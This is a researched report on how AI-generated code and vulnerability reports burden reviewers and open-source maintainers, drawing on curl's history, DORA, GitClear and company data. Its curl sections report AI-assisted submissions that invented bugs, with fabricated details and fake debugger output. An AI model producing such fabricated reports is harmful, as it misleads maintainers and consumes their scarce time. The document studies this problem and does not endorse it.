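# The burden of reviewing AI-generated code: what software engineers and open-source maintainers say

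## How code review works, and the argument that it now sets the pace

In code review, someone other than the author reads and checks a proposed code change before a project accepts it. The practice is routine at software companies and in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, copy and offer to change. It descends from the code inspections that Michael Fagan formalised in 1976, which were long meetings at which a group went through a program line by line. In the lighter modern form, a reviewer opens the change in a review tool, reads it when they have time, and comments next to the relevant lines.

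AI tools built on large language models (LLMs) can now write code from a plain-language request with little human effort, but a person usually still has to check it. Many engineers argue that checking code, rather than writing it, now limits how fast teams can make software. Many open-source maintainers, the often unpaid people who decide what enters a project and keep it working, say much the same. Those who disagree think that projects can reject more submissions, or that AI can do much of the checking too.

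### From an edit to a release

When a programmer fixes a bug, such as one that makes an online shop charge some customers twice, she edits her own copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review. It shows the lines she added and removed, with a description of what she did and why. Opening it starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run on every proposed change. If the program no longer builds or an existing test fails, she finds out without taking up a colleague's time.

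Then a person reads the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, in which the change's author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines. The author answers and revises, sometimes over several rounds, until the reviewers accept or reject the result. Someone with permission then merges the change, or accepts it into the project's code, and the fix reaches customers with the next release. In an open-source project, the maintainers hold that permission, and outside contributors typically can't change the code directly.

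Programmers review code to find defects, but also to improve code that already works. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) reported a survey of 873 programmers at Microsoft. The main reason for reviewing was finding defects for 44% of them and improving working code, for instance by making it more readable or consistent, for 39%. Bacchelli and Bird also sorted 570 actual review comments by subject. Only 14% concerned defects, most of them small logic errors, while 29% proposed improvements.

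Review also spreads knowledge. Bacchelli and Bird had not planned to ask about learning, but all but one of the 17 developers they interviewed mentioned it as a reason for review. In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer known as Glyph points out that a team that wanted only to catch bugs would have just its most rigorous engineers review code, whereas most teams let nearly everyone do it. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (2025), Edward Yang, who submits and reviews changes to the machine-learning library PyTorch, treats review as a way to keep a team in agreement.

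Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) note in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* that open-source maintainers also judge whether a change fits the project's conventions and design. And review makes someone answerable for the code. Matteo Collina chairs the technical steering committee of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. He writes in *The Human in the Loop* (2026) that he would stop being responsible for what he ships the moment he stopped reviewing it.

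### Why reviewers were already scarce

Reviewing a change properly means understanding the code around it. One tester told Bacchelli and Bird that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time", and 91% of the programmers they surveyed said that unfamiliar files take longer. Reviewers who knew the files also found subtler problems, while those who did not tended to comment on naming and style. If the author of a change is the only expert on that code, nobody else can review it well.

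Growing numbers of open pull requests were already straining open-source maintainers before generative AI, according to work cited by Raskin and colleagues. Fewer people can help than a list of contributors suggests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, but made under 2% of the individual changes. Companies have more people who know the code, but not necessarily more who want to review it. Brian Houck, who researches developer productivity, reports in *What are code reviews even for?* (2026) that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review.

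The effort of writing a plausible change used to protect reviewers, because it took hours or days and most careless people did not bother. Frank Wiles, a member of the steering council of the Django web framework, recalls in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (2026) that contributors once had to "carve your PRs out of granite with a chisel" (PRs are pull requests), and calls that effort "a natural gating mechanism". Bad contributions existed then too, but each one took its author some work. Rahman and colleagues describe the arrangement as an implicit contract in which contributors make their changes reviewable and reviewers give their limited attention in return. A generated change can arrive with a polished description and passing tests even if its sender has never read it, so the reviewer has no easy way of knowing whether the sender did the work the contract expects.

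### The argument

The engineer Addy Osmani gives the fullest version in *Agentic Code Review* (2026). Review used to keep up with writing through a "happy accident": a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Nobody had designed the process around that fact. A coding agent, an AI program that carries out programming tasks largely by itself, can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before. Julien Danjou puts rough numbers on the change in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*. A developer who once wrote perhaps two pull requests a day can now produce five or six, while each reviewer can handle only as many as before. (Danjou's company, Mergify, sells merge automation.)

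This argument rests on the claim that a person who writes code by hand ends up knowing what it does and why, whereas when a model generates the code, somebody has to learn this afterwards by reading it. An essay on the website of htmx, a web-development library, adds the conventional wisdom that reading another person's code is harder than writing one's own. Osmani says that agents do weigh alternatives as they work, but the tools usually discard that reasoning, so the reviewer must reconstruct it. He thinks this can be fixed by having the agent attach a record of what it tried and ruled out. Even with that record, someone would still have to decide whether the change was worth making.

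Reviewers can also no longer rely on an author's track record. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he used to review less rigorously when he knew the author's code typically worked, but that he now has to check every pull request as closely as an intern's. Another described an AI-written fix to a mail program that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people view their mail about 99% of the time. The team noticed only after merging it. Catching such a mistake takes someone who knows how customers use the product, and companies cannot quickly hire people with that knowledge.

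Armin Ronacher, a longtime open-source developer, writes in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that "if input grows faster than throughput, you have an accumulating failure." His example is OpenClaw, an open-source project that had more than 2,500 pull requests open in February 2026. Past a certain age, many pull requests become unmergeable because the code they were meant to change has since changed. Ronacher does not think better tools alone will remove the limit on throughput. He argues that as long as machines cannot carry responsibility, the human who carries it must understand what they produce.

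### The arithmetic, and what it assumes

Two invented examples show how the argument works; all the figures in them are illustrative. Suppose that writing takes 30% of the time from idea to release, and that AI makes writing ten times faster. The remaining 70% stays as it was and the 30% shrinks to 3%, so the whole process speeds up by

1 / (0.70 + 0.03) ≈ 1.37 times.

If writing code took no time, the whole process would be 1 / 0.70, or about 1.43, times as fast. Engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. Once writing is fast, speeding it up further gains almost nothing, and the only large savings left are in the other 70%.

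That calculation is too optimistic, because it holds the time for the other steps constant. Suppose a team can review 20 changes a day. While its programmers write 18 a day, the queue stays short. If AI doubles their output to 36, the team falls 16 further behind each day. After ten working days, 160 changes are waiting, and a new one waits eight working days for review. If a change used to take ten days from idea to release, including three for writing, it now takes 0.3 days to write, waits eight days for review and spends seven days in the other steps. The total is 15.3 days, which is longer than before the team had AI.

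The result depends on three assumptions, and each is open to attack.

The argument that review sets the pace assumes that review time per change stays fixed. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) argue in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* that total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a human must check or approve any part of each. That is true, but total review time can grow without creating a bottleneck. If better explanations or an AI reviewer (a tool that uses a language model to comment on pull requests) halved the time per change, the team above could review 40 changes a day and would keep up. The time per change can also increase. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 60% of respondents said they had encountered overly large changes more often since AI-assisted writing began, while 13% said less often.

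The argument also assumes that the number of reviewers stays fixed. This looks weakest inside companies, where programmers who spend less time writing code could spend more time reviewing it. Houck's 7% suggests that they would not enjoy the extra reviewing, but it doesn't show that they couldn't do it. The assumption is stronger in open source, because most of the people with time to send changes are not people maintainers trust to review them.

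Finally, the argument assumes that every change has to go through review, but some engineers who make it say that not all of theirs do. threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* describes often leaving the code behind a program's visible screens unread, as long as it looks good and works. Osmani would decide how much human review a change needs by what happens when it breaks, how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it. He thinks a lone developer with no users can reasonably let AI review almost everything. In the example, the queue stops growing if 16 of the 36 daily changes can safely go without human review, which is easy for a game prototype but may be impossible for a payments system.

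The queue can also disappear because reviewers read less carefully. In the same Newman survey, 47% said that they more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, against 19% who said less often. One developer said of colleagues in a hurry, "They want an approval, they don't want a review." A team in this position may see no delay but have to deal with defects later.

### How widely engineers share the complaint

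Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Among those asked who had worked in the field before AI-assisted writing, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. These are self-reports from a company that encourages AI use, and only about 9% of the people invited took part, but the gap is wide. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed by the publisher LeadDev named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored that survey, so it deserves less weight.

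*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an earlier study by Baltes, Cheong and Treude, documents the complaint in engineers' own words. AI slop is low-quality AI-generated material that someone submits without adequate checking. In September 2025 the three researchers searched Hacker News and three programming forums on Reddit for the phrase "AI slop" and labelled the 1,154 posts they collected by theme. The three main themes were review friction, declining quality, and the wider forces behind slop, such as employers who impose AI tools. One reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code", and one team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers.

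The sample cannot show how common any of this is. People who write "AI slop" have already made up their minds about the material, and the search missed both critics who use other words and engineers who are content. The researchers also dropped one thread because it dealt with successful uses of AI. Review friction emerged as one of the three themes because the researchers linked their labels by hand and an algorithm grouped the labels by those links, not because of a count of posts. They say that their frequencies do not generalise to developers at large. The posts do show what the burden consists of for the people who feel it, at least as of September 2025, when the tools were weaker than they are now.

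Three questions divide those who accept the argument from those who do not. The first is whether the burden comes from bad output or from volume. Better models would fix bad output but might increase the volume. At curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, false AI-generated security reports largely gave way during 2026 to accurate ones, which still arrived in high volume. The second question is whether the burden affects what teams deliver, which Google's software-delivery research programme, DORA, and the code-analytics company GitClear have both tried to measure. The third is whether reviewing can be automated. If it can, the 20 in the example could rise as fast as the 36, though someone would still have to be responsible for the result.

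## Open-source maintainers: from false reports to too many valid ones

Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago and still works on it full time. He estimates that phones, cars, televisions and servers contain about thirty billion copies. Since 2024 he has regularly published figures on the vulnerability reports curl receives, which are claims, usually private, that the program has a security flaw. In 2026 accurate reports largely replaced the false ones, but the workload did not ease, so curl is a good test of whether the burden comes from bad AI output or from its volume.

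### False reports that took longer to refute

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for valid vulnerability reports, on HackerOne's platform. The money attracted some people who ran a scanner over the code and sent in whatever it flagged. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg (2024) compared their reports to the most stupid spam emails, which are quick to recognise and delete. By then curl had received 415 reports, of which 64 described real vulnerabilities and 77 described ordinary bugs or similar problems.

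Two reports from late 2023 worried him more. The day before curl was due to disclose a serious vulnerability, a user claimed the details had already leaked. The text mixed up facts from older security issues, and the user mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, so the team closed the report quickly.

The other report arrived on 28 December and described a buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code. A buffer overflow is a bug in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The report was written in good English and included a proposed fix, and the sender had a decent reputation score on HackerOne. Within 19 minutes Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He asked the sender where it was, received more invented details, and closed the report that afternoon.

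He concluded that a more convincing false report does more damage, because someone has to check every claim and a plausible one takes longer to refute. Security comes before almost everything else at curl, so checking these reports takes time away from fixing bugs that users run into.

In May 2025 Stenberg announced that anyone submitting a report to curl would have to say whether they had used AI, and that the project would instantly ban anyone who sent AI slop. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the post in full. In it, Stenberg said curl was "effectively being DDoSed", comparing the reports to the floods of traffic that attackers use to knock websites offline. He added that curl had not yet received one valid report made with AI's help.

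The same month, someone reported an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts Stenberg's talk at the FOSDEM developers' conference, where he said that the report attributed the problem to a function curl does not have and that the debugger output was fake. He said he had wasted far too much time on it. The new rules did not help much, because people admitted to using AI in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it, and anyone he banned could open a new account the next day.

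In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions to curl were AI slop and about 5% reported genuine vulnerabilities. He suspected that AI had also written many of the other bad reports, but he couldn't be certain. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members, perhaps for 30 minutes and sometimes for up to three hours each. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

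The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the share of reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities had fallen from above 15% to below 5% since the start of 2025. He wanted to remove the incentive to make up flaws. He did not blame AI alone, because he thought reporters had become more eager to exaggerate a finding and argue about it than to help fix it.

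### The cost of each real vulnerability

The July 2025 figures allow a rough estimate of what the false reports cost. A report that takes three people half an hour each uses 1.5 person-hours, and one that takes four people three hours each uses 12. If 5% of reports are valid, the team handles 20 for every real vulnerability. The cost per real vulnerability is then between

20 × 1.5 = 30 person-hours and 20 × 12 = 240 person-hours.

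These bounds are rough. The higher one is calculated as if every report took as long as the slowest ones, and even the lower one may be too high, because many poor reports never needed three people. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, a review of the bounty's first five and a half years, Stenberg wrote that the team normally got rid of rubbish in a few minutes, and that the worst reports were the quickest to dismiss. He said the exceptions were long reports that looked good. AI had made those easy to produce, and one of them could take up all the time of a volunteer with three hours a week.

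### Accurate reports, and more of them

The project had moved its reporting to GitHub when the bounty ended, but found it unsatisfactory and returned to HackerOne in March 2026. The reports changed at once. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports that were confirmed was back at 15–16%. Almost every report still showed signs of AI use. In *The pressure*, he wrote that by May reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day.

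An accurate report also creates work that a false one does not. After confirming the flaw, somebody has to judge its severity, write a patch, find out which version introduced it and write a public advisory, while corresponding with the person who reported it. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work. For the first time, his wife said she was concerned about his hours, and he worried about his teammates.

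At the 2026 confirmation rate of 15–16%, the team handles six or seven reports for each real vulnerability. If each report takes as long to assess as in 2025, that is about 10 to 80 person-hours per vulnerability, a third of the earlier estimate. But the team's total workload has grown because more reports are arriving. Assessing seven a week takes about 10 to 84 person-hours, compared with 3 to 24 for the two a week that arrived in early 2025, and these figures don't include time for fixes.

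In July 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg wrote that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days his colleagues felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing pull requests for new features and filling gaps in the documentation, which they had neglected because of security work. No emergency arose. Paying customers still received support during July, but no other company bought a contract to get it, so Stenberg inferred that commercial users were not worried.

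He admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained from the pause. The pause also did not reduce the number of reports being sent. Other security teams he belongs to, which took no break, saw no real slowdown, and in the autumn he described an avalanche at curl with no end in sight.

The curl project next tried to cope by working in public. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity as open issues on GitHub, and has kept only high and critical ones private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg concedes that this doesn't reduce the work each report needs and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before a fix ships, but he hopes more people will share the work.

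### Forty-five claims and one serious flaw

In late October a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. On 5 November Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, rating one medium severity and the rest low. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining claim had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

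Of the 45 claims, 41 pointed to something that needed fixing, though mostly not to what Anthropic's email had announced. Stenberg found the reports high in quality, but they were far too long and far too often described bugs as vulnerabilities. Some included a patch that was almost right, but more often a person had to work through the text and write the fix. Users had never encountered many of the bugs. Stenberg may reconsider taking part if later scans produce equally trivial findings.

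| Period | Reports received | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five and a half years of the bounty | about 6 a month | 15% | 19% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% | – |
| 2026, before Anthropic's scan | more than one a day (May) | 15–16% (April) | about 43% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

The confirmed rate understates how much the reports improved. About a third of reports identified a real problem of any kind in the bounty's first years, and well over half did in 2026. The 11% for Anthropic's scan is not strictly comparable with the earlier rates, because curl had by then adopted a stricter standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

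The same service also found a much more serious flaw. On 15 September, Luna Tong at Anthropic, using OSS Scanner, reported a vulnerability now publicly listed as CVE-2026-92392. It is a use-after-free bug, in which a program releases memory but later uses it as though it still held the old contents. If someone uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could interrupt the upload so that curl wrote data from the server into the released memory and then ran it as code.

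The attack needs an upload of roughly the right size, knowledge of the victim's system and a particular sequence of memory allocations. Stenberg thinks a crash is the more likely result. The team still rated the flaw high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. It confirmed the report within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. If Tong had sent the report during the July pause, the fix might have come weeks later.

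Some opponents of AI tell Stenberg to ignore anything made with it. He answers that a vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it. Refusing to give it a CVE number would not work either, because someone else would issue one through the CVE system's appeals process. Some of the maintainers also sell support for curl and owe those customers secure releases. The current reports are typically correct, so he does not call them slop. He can, however, reject more of the far-fetched ones, such as those that depend on combinations of options nobody is likely to use.

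### Why the reports changed

The end of the bounty and better AI models could both explain why the slop disappeared. Their effects cannot be fully separated using curl's record, because the bounty closed at the end of January, the project changed platform twice by March, and models were improving throughout.

Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were guessing for money. Stenberg had long suspected that money was a large part of the problem. Payments ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and he thought the top prize was why so many reporters called their findings critical. But the lack of a bounty cannot explain why the number of reports then doubled, or why so many more of them were right. Projects that pay no bounty can also get slop. Brockmeier reports that an audience member at the FOSDEM talk said reports had risen 600% at a project that had never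 paid for any. Stenberg posted on 4 February that ending the bounty might not make much difference, though four days of data could not show much.

Better models are a more convincing explanation for the accurate reports. They can now write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. Stenberg says this used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". A reporter who runs the reproducer can check whether the flaw is real before reporting it.

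The skill of the person using the tools also mattered. By the time of the talk, Stenberg had used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed, while strangers were still sending him reports of made-up bugs. Capable tools therefore existed before the false reports stopped. Better models probably brought most of the increase in accurate reports, and the end of the bounty probably helped reduce the false ones, though nobody has measured by how much.

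### Whether curl is typical

In 2025, Stenberg published a comparison by HackerOne of curl and other open-source projects that paid bounties on its platform. Over four quarters, the number of reports rose sharply at curl but stayed flat or fell slightly at programmes such as those of Ruby, Node and Rails, which are widely used tools for building web software. Those programmes also paid bounties, so money alone can't account for curl's trouble. Stenberg did not know why his project fared worse.

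The accurate reports of 2026 seem to have spread much more widely. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend, people from 27 projects said yes. Those projects included the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python, Django and Ruby, where the number of reports had been flat the year before. Stenberg called the poll unscientific. It reached people who follow him, and he listed only the projects that agreed, so it shows that the trend extends well beyond curl but can't be used to estimate the share of projects affected.

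### Pull requests: the slop continues

Stenberg says curl has had no such trouble with pull requests, because automatic tests reject the bad ones before a person looks at them. Other projects have had trouble. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular and mature projects on GitHub for pull requests whose titles or labels marked them as slop, AI junk or AI spam. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 from 76 projects, the earliest from July 2024.

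Maintainers flagged few pull requests as slop until the autumn of 2025. They flagged 62 of those opened in January 2026 and 342 of those opened in May, and the numbers for June and July were almost as high. This peak came after slop had nearly vanished from curl's security reports, so better models did not end slop everywhere, possibly because a reporter can test whether a vulnerability is real, whereas the value of a pull request depends on what the project wants. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise may reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop".

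The maintainers' reasons fit this explanation. They gave no reason in 439 cases. In the others, they most often cited the project's AI policy (141 cases), changes that made no sense to them (122) or work that looked AI-generated (117). They called 92 pull requests pointless and 76 duplicates of others still open. Only 42 failed to build. Few were unusually large, and half changed 37 lines or fewer. About 14% of the senders said at the outset that they had used AI.

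Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%, whereas a study from before AI coding tools found that projects merged about 85%. A low rate is expected here, because a maintainer who labels a pull request slop has usually decided to reject it. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours. That is elapsed time, and a maintainer who closes a pull request without comment may have spent only a minute on it.

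Slop was also spread very unevenly. Two projects, the machine-learning library transformers and the Python library click, received about 42% of the slop, while half of the affected projects had fewer than five cases. The 76 affected projects are under 1% of those searched, but this is a minimum because many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them. Raskin and colleagues also cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz, Miller and others that does not rely on such labels. It found more pull requests in 2025 and lower merge rates, especially for people who contributed only once.

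Maintainers' own estimates are much higher. In the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* (2026), maintainers estimated that slop made up 25% of incoming pull requests, and 31% in large projects. 59% said contributions had grown since generative AI arrived. The foundation is a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, and the software company Red Hat sponsored the survey. Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, adds that 64% of maintainers in projects with more than 50 contributors said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened review, and that burnout had replaced code quality as their main worry.

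These percentages come from a small sample. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports 234 respondents, including both contributors and maintainers, so those running large projects must be fewer. Respondents estimated the share of slop rather than counting it, and people with a slop problem had more reason to answer. The survey's 25% and the 76 projects found by Raskin and colleagues measure different things, and the true extent of the problem could lie anywhere between them.

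The same respondents also reported benefits from AI. Those who use it said it cut their reviewing time by more than 40%, and three in four maintainers use it to help vet submissions. Six in ten developers said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. Either the people who send slop did not answer the survey, or careful checking is not enough when the person doing it does not know the project.

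## Software teams: what delivery and code-quality studies measured

The evidence so far comes mostly from people describing their own workload. If reviewing now limits how fast teams make software, it should affect what they deliver. Researchers have looked for this effect in surveys, the history of millions of lines of code, and one company's internal records of who reviewed what.

### DORA: less stable releases, but faster review

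DORA asks people how their team is doing and combines the answers into scores. Delivery throughput covers how long a change takes to reach users, how often the team releases, and how soon it recovers when a release fails. Delivery stability covers how many releases cause failures and how many were unplanned fixes for bugs users ran into.

In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024), a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% lower stability and 1.5% lower throughput, but also with 3.4% better code quality, 7.5% better documentation and 3.1% faster code review. Nearly 3,000 people took part that year. The widely quoted figure of 39,000 is the total for DORA's decade of research, although InfoQ's *2024 Accelerate State of DevOps Report Shows Pros and Cons of AI* (2024) gives it as the size of the survey.

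The percentages come from a statistical model. DORA asked respondents how much they relied on AI, both in general and for tasks such as writing code or tests. Answers to seven of these questions tended to rise and fall together, so DORA combined them into one adoption score. The model predicts the stability score from the adoption score, holding constant other differences between respondents that might affect both. The 7.2% is the predicted fall in stability when adoption is 25% higher.

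DORA compared different people at one time and used a statistical model to try to approximate an experiment. It did not follow teams as they increased their AI use by a quarter and count their failures. If teams that already had trouble with releases were keener to try AI, and the model did not account for this, the results would wrongly attribute existing problems to AI. The outcomes are also partly opinions, since "code quality", for instance, means how satisfied respondents were with their code.

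DORA had expected better code and faster review to improve delivery, as they had in earlier years. Its 2024 report hypothesised that AI lets people write more code in the same time, which makes each change bigger. DORA's past surveys had linked bigger changes to slower and less stable delivery. Later data support the link between AI and bigger changes. *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, an analysis of more than 400 organisations by DX, a company that sells productivity measurement, found that AI-authored code and the size of pull requests had both nearly doubled.

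The faster reviews are hard to reconcile with the view that review is the limiting step, since more AI use should then slow reviews down. Each review could get shorter while the queue gets longer, but respondents also reported that the time for changes to be approved for release, including waiting, was 1.3% shorter. DORA concluded that AI was relieving a bottleneck in review. About 49% of the respondents who reviewed code already relied on AI for it to some extent.

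DORA added that faster reviews aren't necessarily thorough, because people may be trusting AI too much. Less thorough reviewing would be consistent with the fall in stability, since defects that reviewers miss turn up after release. But the survey did not measure thoroughness, so its results can't distinguish the effects of careless reviewing from those of oversized changes or inadequate testing.

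A year later the link with throughput had reversed. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), higher AI adoption went with higher throughput but still with lower stability. DORA attributed this to teams adapting for speed before their underlying systems could handle it safely. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed came first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second". The survey had nearly 5,000 respondents, according to *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025). RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, reported that 90% of them used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day.

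Better models, more practice or a different set of respondents could explain the reversal. Review backlogs were not, on the whole, slowing delivery for teams that used more AI, but those teams may have been releasing changes that nobody had examined closely enough.

### GitClear: churn and duplicated code

A team can also deliver on time while its code gets harder to maintain. GitClear (2024) looked for signs of this in 153 million lines that programmers changed between January 2020 and December 2023. Its main projection was that code churn in 2024 would be double its 2021 level.

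If a programmer adds 200 lines of code, and she or a colleague deletes or rewrites 12 of them within two weeks, churn is 6%. Some churn is healthy, since programmers try things out, but a rising rate may mean that programmers are adding more code before it is ready.

GitClear also tracks duplicated code. Suppose the shop calculates a discount in three places: the basket, the invoice and the confirmation email. A careful programmer writes the calculation once and uses it in all three places. An AI tool that gets three separate requests may write it three times. The copies work just as well until the discount rule changes, and then somebody has to find and correct all three. A reviewer who sees only the corrected basket may not know that the other two exist.

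These measures of code quality are only indirect evidence about review. GitClear did not record how long reviews took or whether anyone reviewed the code. It inferred AI's effect from the fact that churn rose as Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, became popular, but much else changed in the industry between 2020 and 2023. The doubling was a projection for a year that had barely begun. GitClear also sells code analytics, which customers have more reason to buy if they are worried about their code.

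The follow-ups mostly show the same pattern. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million lines and to the end of 2024. It reported a fourfold rise in cloned code and found that, for the first time, programmers were copying more lines than they moved. Moved lines are often a sign of tidying, such as taking the discount calculation out of the basket code so that the invoice code can use it too. GitClear's later summary, *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, shows copied lines rising from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025, and moved lines falling from 25% to below 10%. The 2025 figures also appear to be projections, since the data stopped in 2024.

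In January 2026 GitClear compared individual programmers and found that heavy AI users produced nine times as much churn as non-users, but also four to ten times as much code that lasted. If a non-user writes 95 lines that last and 5 that churn, a heavy user would write 380 to 950 that last and 45 that churn. Churn would then make up about 5% to 11% of the heavy user's code, compared with 5% of the non-user's. On those figures heavy users might be no more careless than anyone else, though reviewers would still have far more to read. GitClear acknowledges that the gap in output partly reflects which programmers use AI most.

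The largest follow-up, by GitClear and the toolmaker GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev (2026) reports that a quarter of commits (recorded sets of edits) were AI-assisted. Code reuse was well below its pre-AI level, and eight measures of maintainability had got worse. Programmers also reorganised old code 74% less than in 2023.

In November 2024, GitHub published a randomised trial with results that favoured Copilot, its own product. In the trial, 202 experienced programmers wrote part of a small web server, about half of them with Copilot. Those with Copilot were 53% more likely to pass all ten tests. Programmers who reviewed the code without knowing who had used Copilot were also 5% more likely to approve code written with it.

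GitHub sells Copilot, so it has as much at stake as GitClear. Random assignment rules out the possibility that better programmers chose to use the tool, which GitClear's data cannot do. But the participants wrote a small program from scratch, so they had no older code to duplicate, and nobody had to maintain the program afterwards. Copilot could easily help people write a correct short program while adding to the clutter in a large one. The evidence on maintenance is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment in which programmers who took over AI-assisted code found it no harder to work with.

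### A company that doubled its pull requests

The study by He and colleagues is the most direct test of whether review holds teams back, because it uses records of reviews. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests merged per engineer per month. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

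In a study by He and colleagues, developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months. They cautiously estimate that AI raised output by about 46% and that the rest of the increase came from a wider upward trend. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the higher count by splitting up their work.

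The company as a whole had 3.1 times as many pull requests, partly because more people were writing code, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages don't show how much the absolute numbers changed, so the table converts them to counts for every 100 pull requests the company had at the start. It treats the shares and the volume as if they covered the same months.

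| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, little more than the growth in the number of reviewers. Nearly all the additional work was merged either with an approval and no comments or with no human review, and the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. Each reviewer's capacity for careful review hardly changed, as the argument about bottlenecks assumes, but output grew because most changes no longer had to go through careful review.

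Review also got slower. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers needed longer to examine them rather than that authors had more to fix. Before the surge, nine in ten of the pull requests that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests did shrink again, but only because more pull requests skipped careful review.

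Changes nearly doubled in size, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Engineers who submitted AI-written changes were also not disproportionately likely to open a bug fix soon afterwards. This is evidence against DORA's worry about large changes, at least at this company. It might also mean that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary.

But reversals capture only part of what review is for. Few of the review comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified were about defects, so most of what reviewers used to ask for would never have led to a reversal. If the code is now less readable, or fewer people understand it, the company will find out when someone has to change it. In their study, He and colleagues had no data on outages or customer-reported defects, and they regard this well-funded, enthusiastic company as close to a best case.

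The decline in human review is smaller in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers repositories from 224 organisations, reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, the same as before coding agents existed. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for most of it.

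### From code to releases

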